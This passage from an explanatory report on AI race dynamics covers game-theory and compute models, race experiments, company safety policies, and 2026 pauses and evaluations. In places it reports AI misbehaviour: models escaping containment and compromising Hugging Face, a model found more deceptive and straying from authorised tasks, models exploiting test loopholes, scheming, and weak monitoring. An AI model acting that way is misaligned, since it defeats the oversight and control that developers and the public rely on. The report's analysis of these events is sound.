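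Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is for developers to deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Removing the problem entirely would require a deposit of 2*D*, twice one player's loss from a global catastrophe, and Tan admits that a deposit this large is impossible. Smaller deposits would still raise the value at which a player deploys. The second is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a promise to distribute any extremely large profits from AI. In the example, the follower would need about 45 percent of the value of safe AGI.

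In the ordinary market, a company can come second and still earn a large share of the revenue. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI sold less than Anthropic but still had nearly two fifths of the two companies' combined revenue. Tan's model applies to a prize that the winner keeps for itself, such as military dominance or a permanent lead in research. It applies much less well if the companies are mainly competing for subscribers.

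Tan also thinks that inspections would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, but that a player that learned its rival was about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that openness becomes dangerous when a small lead decides the race. Inspections would work better if the loser could count on a share of the prize.

### When competition can make AI safer

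All these models assume that safety work slows developers down. It often does, since a month of testing delays a release. But some safety work also improves the product. A business wants an agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete its files, so a developer that trains models to behave this way may sell more of them. Competition then pushes developers to do such work, just as it pushes them to lower prices.

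Customers can also punish carelessness if they discover it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams sell products along the way and divide the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team that is found out loses all its customers. Suppose an unsafe team works twice as fast as its one safe rival, so it gets two thirds of the market instead of half. If the chance of discovery is one quarter, its expected share is three quarters of two thirds, which is one half. If the chance is any higher, the team would expect a larger share by being safe, before counting the money saved on safety and the prize at the end of the race.

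Independent tests help customers notice problems, and most customers can already switch to another model fairly easily, so a developer whose problems are discovered could lose business. A large prize for winning the race makes that loss matter less, because a team that expects to dominate the world in two years can accept losing some customers now.

One developer's caution can spread to others under certain conditions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect on private firms. But in Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs.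 If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The condition always holds for two labs, but the prize must be more than three times that value for three labs and more than eight times for four. A promise of restraint is therefore most likely to lead rivals to slow down when there are only two serious competitors.

Customer demand is best at making developers address dangers that customers notice and suffer from themselves. A bank will leave a supplier whose model leaks its data. It has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a model that might escape its developer's control, because that protection would also benefit its competitors and everyone else. A developer could therefore satisfy all its customers and still underinvest in preventing the kind of catastrophe described in these race models.

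## Whether cheaper compute lowers spending on safety

Developers run safety tests, experiments and extra training on the same kinds of chips that they use to make models more capable. When compute gets cheaper, they can afford more safety work and more capability work, so the effect on safety depends on whether the extra safety work keeps up with the extra danger from more capable models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a race model to find out when it does. Developers in their model must use compute to improve performance, whereas in the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues each team's capability is random.

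### What compute buys

Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit. It uses an amount Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety, with these results:

performance: p = B · Xp^β

safety: s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Safety, *s*, is measured in odds. If *s* is 4, the odds are 4 to 1 that the developer will not cause a disaster, a probability of 80 percent. *B* and *A* are the developer's productivity in each kind of work, while β and α measure how strongly its results respond to more compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double performance.

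The key number, θ (theta), measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer adds safety compute. A high θ means a large safety tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe. θ could be negative where customers want only safe products, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

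A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a developer that performs three times as well as its only rival wins 75 percent of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer takes a loss of *d*. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding one, the chance that both do is only 64 percent.

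### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Putting the equation for performance into the one for safety gives

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ).

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer buys *c* times as much for each purpose. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by c^α, and the extra performance multiplies them by c^(−θβ). Together they multiply the odds by c^(α−θβ), which is less than 1 when θ is greater than α/β. If developers are identical, more expensive compute therefore raises safety only when θ is above that threshold, and cheaper compute raises it when θ is below.

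Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with α and β both at 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or 0.84. If those odds start at 4 to 1, they fall to 3.36 to 1, which lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 77 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19, raising them to 4.76 to 1 and the chance to 83 percent.

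These calculations keep the split between performance and safety fixed, but real developers would reconsider it. Jensen and colleagues therefore searched for the Nash equilibrium by computer, having each developer repeatedly choose its best response to the others until none could do better by changing. The condition on θ held at the many combinations of values they tested, though this is not a mathematical proof.

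To see the effect of the new split, suppose two identical developers each have odds of 4 to 1, α and β are 0.5, and the developers would lose only the prize in a disaster (*d* = 0). If the price of compute halves, the equations give the following changes.

| After the price halves | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each developer buys | 1.9 times as much | 2.1 times as much |
| Share of compute used for safety | 50% → 54% | 33% → 31% |
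| Money spent on safety | Up 3% | Down 5% |
| Each developer's chance of avoiding disaster | 80% → 79% | 80% → 82% |

When safety deteriorates, developers shift compute towards it because extra safety work then does more good. For example, raising the odds of a safe outcome from 3:1 to 4:1 increases its probability by five percentage points, compared with about one point for a rise from 9:1 to 10:1. This shift reduces the fall in safety but does not prevent it.

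In both columns, spending on safety and safety itself move in opposite directions. After compute gets cheaper, a developer may spend more on safety and still make more dangerous AI, or spend less and make safer AI. So a safety budget, or the share of compute used for safety, is a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how much harder it has become to make AI safe.

### Subsidies for compute

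A government or cloud provider can also make compute cheaper for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that, if *d* is above zero, a large enough subsidy can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as desired. The other developers can then barely compete, so the favoured one no longer needs to put everything into performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

A small subsidy can have the opposite effect. Unless θ is low, the favoured developer uses the discount to increase performance faster than safety, and its rivals are still close enough to compete. A programme that starts small and grows might therefore raise the risk before lowering it.

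The result for very large subsidies also depends on the prize having a fixed value. If better AI is worth more, a developer without serious rivals still has a reason to keep improving performance. AI companies do earn more from better AI, so a subsidised monopoly would probably be less careful than the result implies.

When only a moderate subsidy is possible, it matters who gets it. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and halve the price of compute for one of them. If safety is cheap (low θ) and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the stronger one is worse, because the weaker one falls further behind and skimps on safety. If safety is expensive, both already skimp on it. Helping the stronger developer then reduces the competitive pressure on it, while helping the weaker one makes the race closer.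 But at the highest values of θ, it is best to subsidise neither.

The model only partly supports giving a subsidy to the more cautious developer. Suppose one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is easy. Subsidizing the first is better if their beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster, but it often reduces safety if their beliefs differ only somewhat.

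Caution can also mean fearing a disaster more, which the model represents with a higher *d*. Under many assumptions, subsidising the less worried developer is then better. That developer reacts strongly to competition, so it cuts back on safety if its cautious rival is subsidised, and the rival may not be able to make up for this. The cautious developer cuts back less when its rival gets the subsidy. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that cares only about safety, but the developers in this race also want to win. An investor who gives cheap compute to the most responsible company therefore can't assume that the race becomes safer.

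Subsidising only safety compute would avoid some of these problems, but developers could just as easily use chips bought for safety research to train more capable models. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer a discount in return for a promised level of safety. Someone would have to check that the developer kept its promise, and Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell from capability research because the same work can serve both.

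### How much safety compute can buy

Jensen and colleagues chose values for θ rather than measuring it. They also had little evidence for α, mainly work from 2021 and 2022 in which results on some safety benchmarks improved with compute. They acknowledged that there was far less research on safety than on performance. A model that gives fewer harmful answers on a benchmark may be no less likely to cause a disaster.

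Research on oversight comes closer to measuring θ. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, including a debate and a search for deliberately hidden flaws in code. Each side gets an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, which depends on its general ability. If the supervised system gains 200 points and its supervisor gains 100, the supervisor's odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8. The scores flatten out when a system is too weak to play or too strong to improve further. If real oversight works similarly, θ varies, and the effect of cheaper compute could reverse as AI advances. But the games measure ability rather than compute, so they don't provide a value of θ for the model.

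There is better evidence that more compute can improve safety work. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, found that automated tests needed far more compute to bring out some kinds of misbehaviour than others, which suggests that testing with more compute would reveal more kinds.

Compute can also replace some researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train out faults such as deception and flattery, one fault at a time. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers each submitted a single idea and could not revise it. Even so, it suggests that α may be higher now than in 2023, when safety research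 depended more on people.

These faults are easy to recognise, so working on them suits an agent that learns by trial and error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a more ambitious programme, in which each generation of AI agents works out how to make the next one safe. The programme must produce a reliable estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming, or secretly working towards goals of its own. It depends on the original agents not scheming and on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last. Cheaper compute would let developers run more of these AI safety researchers for the same money, but it could also widen the gap in capability between generations.

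Gan's companion paper on dividing compute shows how much depends on such assumptions. In its main scenario, half of all safety learning needs no compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore increases learning by only about a fifth. Raising it to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the lab does more of the safety work early.

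Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. Under that assumption, cheaper compute looks dangerous, because if every lab's compute doubled and the shares stayed the same, capability research would speed up but safety research would not. Gan also tries a version in which the amount matters, but neither version is based on measurements.

Company figures can't yet settle the question either. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety in one week of July 2026. Anthropic calls this estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and some of the compute for filters that catch dangerous requests. The company adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. One week at one company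 can't show how spending responds to prices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company would expect its figures, including this one, to change if developers coordinated their pace. Competition may therefore affect the share of compute used for safety, though the company doesn't say in which direction.

### What the price trends imply

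The price *r* in the model is closest to the cost of using a chip, not the price of a given ability, which has fallen much faster because of better methods. A better method for building capable models raises *B*, the performance a developer gets from its compute, but doesn't improve safety unless it also helps safety research.

Suppose θ is 0.5, so that cheaper compute would make AI safer. A new method makes performance compute three times as effective, and the developer doesn't change its total spending or how it divides that spending between safety and performance. If the odds of a safe outcome were 4 to 1, they fall to about 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance. If the method also makes safety compute three times as effective, the odds rise to 5.3 to 1, an 84 percent chance. The table shows the direction of each effect for identical developers.

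| Trend | If θ is above α/β | If θ is between 0 and α/β |
|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper, as over the long run | Less safe | Safer |
| Chip rents rise, as in 2026 | Safer | Less safe |
| Methods improve for performance only | Less safe | Less safe |
| Methods improve for safety only | Safer | Safer |

Much of the recent fall in the price of a given ability belongs in the third row, except where the same methods also help safety researchers. That part of the fall is a stronger reason for concern than cheap chips, because it matters whether or not θ is above the threshold.

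The rise in compute rents in 2026 is a poor natural experiment, because developers with long contracts largely escaped it. In the model, this is closer to a subsidy for some developers than to a higher price for all. The price of compute relative to the prize also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic kept buying compute as their revenue soared. If the prize they expected grew faster than the rents they actually paid, compute became cheaper for them relative to the prize.

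Jensen and colleagues also assume a fixed number of developers, although cheaper compute makes it easier for new ones to enter. Suppose a fall in prices raises each developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 82 percent but brings in a third competitor. The chance of no disaster then falls from 64 percent with two developers to 55 percent with three, even before the extra competition makes anyone less careful. High rents could have the opposite effect by keeping start-ups out, though start-ups far behind the frontier matter little.

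A government could raise the price of compute by taxing chips. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether such a tax should fund safety research. The tax alone would make identical developers safer only if θ is above the threshold. Spending the revenue on safety methods that every developer could use would also raise *A*, which helps at any value of θ.

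## How people and companies behave under competitive pressure

The models of a race assume that competitors give up safety whenever doing so improves their chances of winning. Researchers can use experiments to test whether people playing such a game do this, at least for small sums of money. Companies' published rules and their actions in 2026 are also evidence, with real stakes but no control group.

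### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

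Each round also paid a few points, depending on both choices.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe play therefore earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Losers did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

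Under these rules, playing unsafely once in a while is attractive even at the highest risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum setback risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who is unsafe once wins the race with a setback risk of only 10 percent, and can expect about 99 points. A player who is unsafe in all nine rounds can expect only about 12.

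Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict how people would play. But players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their gambling choices predicted almost nothing about how they played.

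The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, where the figure was 64 percent. That difference is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant in the main regressions. The groups also differed in other ways. About two thirds of the players in the new group were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 percent group.

An exploratory analysis, not planned in advance, covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely (a coefficient of 0.607 in a logistic regression, and e^0.607 ≈ 1.8). A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of playing unsafely would do so about 65 percent of the time.

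This result does not show that one player's recklessness caused the other's. A rival's move is partly a reaction to what the player did earlier, and some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. In a second regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the coefficient falls to 0.282, which corresponds to odds 1.3 times as high and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.

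The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it stops being significant when the regression excludes each player's first move. But after a player's own unsafe move, the coefficients suggest slightly more unsafe play by those who were ahead.

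The game's rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is far behind risks almost nothing by playing unsafely. Unsafe play that looks like fear of losing could therefore be a rational choice. A real AI developer in third place can suffer a setback even if it doesn't win.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, and it compared the models with the human players from the first experiment, so it does not independently confirm that experiment's results.

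The models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three small Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, but seemingly for different reasons. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, and a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

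Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, though the payments also changed with the number of players. Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from risk-averse to risk-seeking had a much larger effect, raising unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

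Pham and colleagues also doubt that a model making valid moves always understands the game. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may well do better. Still, the results are mainly a warning against using language models to stand in for people in this kind of research, and they are weak evidence about companies unless companies let AI agents make their safety decisions.

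### What the games can say about companies

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, so without a comparison group who played alone, it can't show whether competition made the players less careful. It can only show how people who are already competing respond to each other.

The risk also fell entirely on the player who took it, unlike the shared danger of an AI disaster, so the game may understate how much risk companies would take. It may also overstate it, because volunteers had only two minutes to decide and £2 at stake, while companies have months, can talk to each other, and have lawyers, regulators and worried employees.

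The experiment gives modest support to the idea that competitors make their own caution depend on their rivals' caution. If this is true of companies, we would expect them to be reluctant to promise safety measures unconditionally. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this reluctance into their policies.

### How much companies invest in safety

The best test would be whether a company's safety investment falls when a rival catches up, but far too little data is public to run it.

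| Kind of investment | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | About 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026 | A trend, and comparable figures from rivals |
| Compute for monitoring | At OpenAI, about 20 percent of the compute used to run the models under watch | The total amount |
| Staff | No comparable figures | An agreed definition of safety work |
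| Testing before release | Occasional press reports | Start and end dates for each model |

SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and is expected to use 20 percent as much compute as the models it watches. The figure does not cover OpenAI's other models or its safety research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass the cost of the monitoring directly to customers.

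In 2023, the company made a different pledge, to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and there is no public account of how much compute the work received. In 2024, as Gan notes, a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

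The effect of competition shows most clearly in how long companies test new models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is plausible, because software can run in a day tests that used to take a team weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety was lost without knowing which tests the company dropped.

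Developers would also learn less from extra testing time than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

Independent ratings mostly grade a company's policies and what it discloses, so they are a poor guide to how much it spends on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours slower AI development, gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index. A company can earn a better grade by publishing more without spending more on safety, and it can lose marks for being honest about its failures.

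### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a policy on severe risks in 2025. These policies typically list dangerous abilities and the protections a model needs once it has them. Most of the commitments are voluntary, so a company can rewrite its policy when following it becomes expensive.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an explicit exception for competition to its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company can now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation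 of its approach to severe risks. The exception therefore appears to stand, although the company has since tightened other rules. There is no known case of OpenAI using the exception.

Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because withholding a model that helps people build weapons prevents less harm once a rival has released a similar one. The weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are comparable. If two companies each had such a clause, one careless release could lead both to lower their standards, much as one player's unsafe move tended to precede another's in the experiment.

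Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and stopped promising to pause regardless of what others did. Under the policy, in force since September 2023, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That wording was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the version from July was still in force.

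Anthropic explains in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) why it is no longer bound by its own safety pauses. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the clearest documented case of competition loosening a safety commitment, because the company itself names competition as a cause.

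The policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on where competitors stand. The first two apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which either could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or come with a rough doubling in the speed of AI progress, probably caused by AI's own contribution to research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
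| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In cases the table doesn't cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but doesn't promise to. Anthropic therefore makes its firmest commitments for situations where it faces the least competition. These rules may already matter, because Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 2026 that it had met the threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

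Anthropic's policy makes it somewhat harder for the company to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role, the decision also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance.

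According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, but a promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing would set the company back, and this one did not. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research (Anthropic, 2026). The old rules would soon have required much more of the company.

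There is less evidence that the rewrite made any model more dangerous. Anthropic concedes in the text that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Competition had weakened the promise but had not yet visibly changed what the company released.

### Changes that competition does not clearly explain

A policy can become looser for other reasons. Anthropic's published changelog makes it possible to compare the stated reasons for five changes.

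| Date | What changed | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months of further training improvements instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Unnecessary complexity |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft of model weights no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The models' abilities did not warrant it |
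| February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to pause | One company cannot keep the world safe alone |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the complete risk reports | Sensitive information in a growing company |

Only the February 2026 change mentions competitors, but the others could still have made it easier to release models on time. The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that security standard. The timing is suspicious, but the technical argument has some basis. The main danger at that level was many users getting past the safeguards, and few employees could have stolen the model.

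Anthropic's October 2024 decision to lengthen the interval between tests has a good explanation. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. A longer interval may have produced better tests. But the same revision removed a requirement to use 1 percent of compute for bringing out those abilities, so outsiders lost one of the few numbers they could have checked.

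Anthropic tightened its policy in other places. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. The company also sets public safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached one of them almost three months early. That goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. But the company describes these goals as targets it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

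### Pauses and delays in 2026

If competition always won, no leading company would stop work or hold back a finished model. Several did in the second half of 2026.

- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, for models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
- From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
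- On 28 September Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- In October Moonshot said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- On 30 November Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

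Incidents best explain OpenAI's two training pauses. In July, before the first pause, its models escaped from a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There was also early evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's framework. The second pause followed another breach of containment. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

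These pauses show that a leading company can stop even when it has strong rivals. But they came after the containment had failed, so competition may still have affected safety. Public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI would have contained its models better from the start under less pressure or made the same mistakes without competitors.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case of restraint, because OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Those are also serious product defects, so concern for customers and concern for safety both favoured restraint.

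OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two to six weeks after the date it had planned for the earlier model, and Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second among all models. The best open-weight rival is still months behind, so a company can delay a release by a few weeks without that rival catching up, though it may lose some customers to its closest competitor. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would accept a six-month delay.

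Moonshot accepted a lower test score as a result of a safety measure, at a time when buyers compare models by their scores. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. But the previous version had scored only 33 percent, so the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot also had a special reason for caution, since it was about to publish the model's weights and could never recall them. Its reputation abroad and the attitude of Chinese regulators may also have mattered, but the company's motives are not public.

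Anthropic paused development nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Its stated aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, and no single accident seems to have triggered the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, also proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. The pause therefore also supports the company's political argument. It may still be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what a company would do if nobody were watching.

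Anthropic was also in a comfortable position, since it had the highest-scoring public model and had recently completed a record share sale. A leader loses less by waiting than a follower does. Halting general releases also need not slow research, because a company can keep training models and using them internally. If the danger comes mainly from AI that automates AI research, a pause in releases leaves much of it in place. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a separate policy for the speed of research.

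### Outside evaluators

Competitive pressure gives a company a reason to judge its own models leniently, and outsiders with enough access can check its judgments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot veto their reports.

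OpenAI followed about a month later with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The order of events suggests that companies may copy each other's safety measures as well as products, although OpenAI's own incidents had given it plenty of reason to invite outsiders in.

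Outside reviewers who are given access to a company can still criticize it, as METR soon did. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

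This criticism is more informative than any of the spending figures. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that safety disappears as the model improves, and companies are competing to improve their models. METR did not say that competition caused the weaknesses, and some of them may exist because the science is immature. But Anthropic could have spent more time on the report or its monitoring before training the next model, and it chose to move faster.

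Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation demands. Comparing each company only with its rivals, as Anthropic's conditional promises partly do, hides the possibility that even the best one falls short.

Outside evaluators are also limited because they depend on the company for access, and the company can narrow the scope of their work or end the arrangement. In some places, the law is beginning to require work that companies previously did voluntarily. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, for instance, explains how the company meets new requirements in California and the European Union. As the law requires more of this work, it becomes harder to tell what companies would do by choice.

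### What experts expect from competition

Because there is so little direct evidence, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated 24 risks in three rounds, and between rounds they could read each other's reasons and change their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", which the researchers defined as rapid development in an AI race that makes the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely.

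The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) if companies and governments carried on as before. This tied it with dangerous capabilities at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, with a margin of error from 12 to 21.6 percent. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

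The experts were more hopeful about practical countermeasures. They estimated that if governments and companies adopted these measures, the chance of catastrophe from competition would fall from above 10 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. The chance would stay above 10 percent for dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power. The panel seems to regard competition as one of the more manageable severe risks.

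These numbers measure the experts' beliefs. The survey can't test whether racing makes unsafe releases more likely, because the definition already includes that claim. The panel also isn't independent of the other research on the subject. Many of the survey's authors also served as its experts, and its authors include Han, who worked on both experiments, and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The survey predates the events of 2026, including Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's escaped models.

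## How the race argument affects regulation

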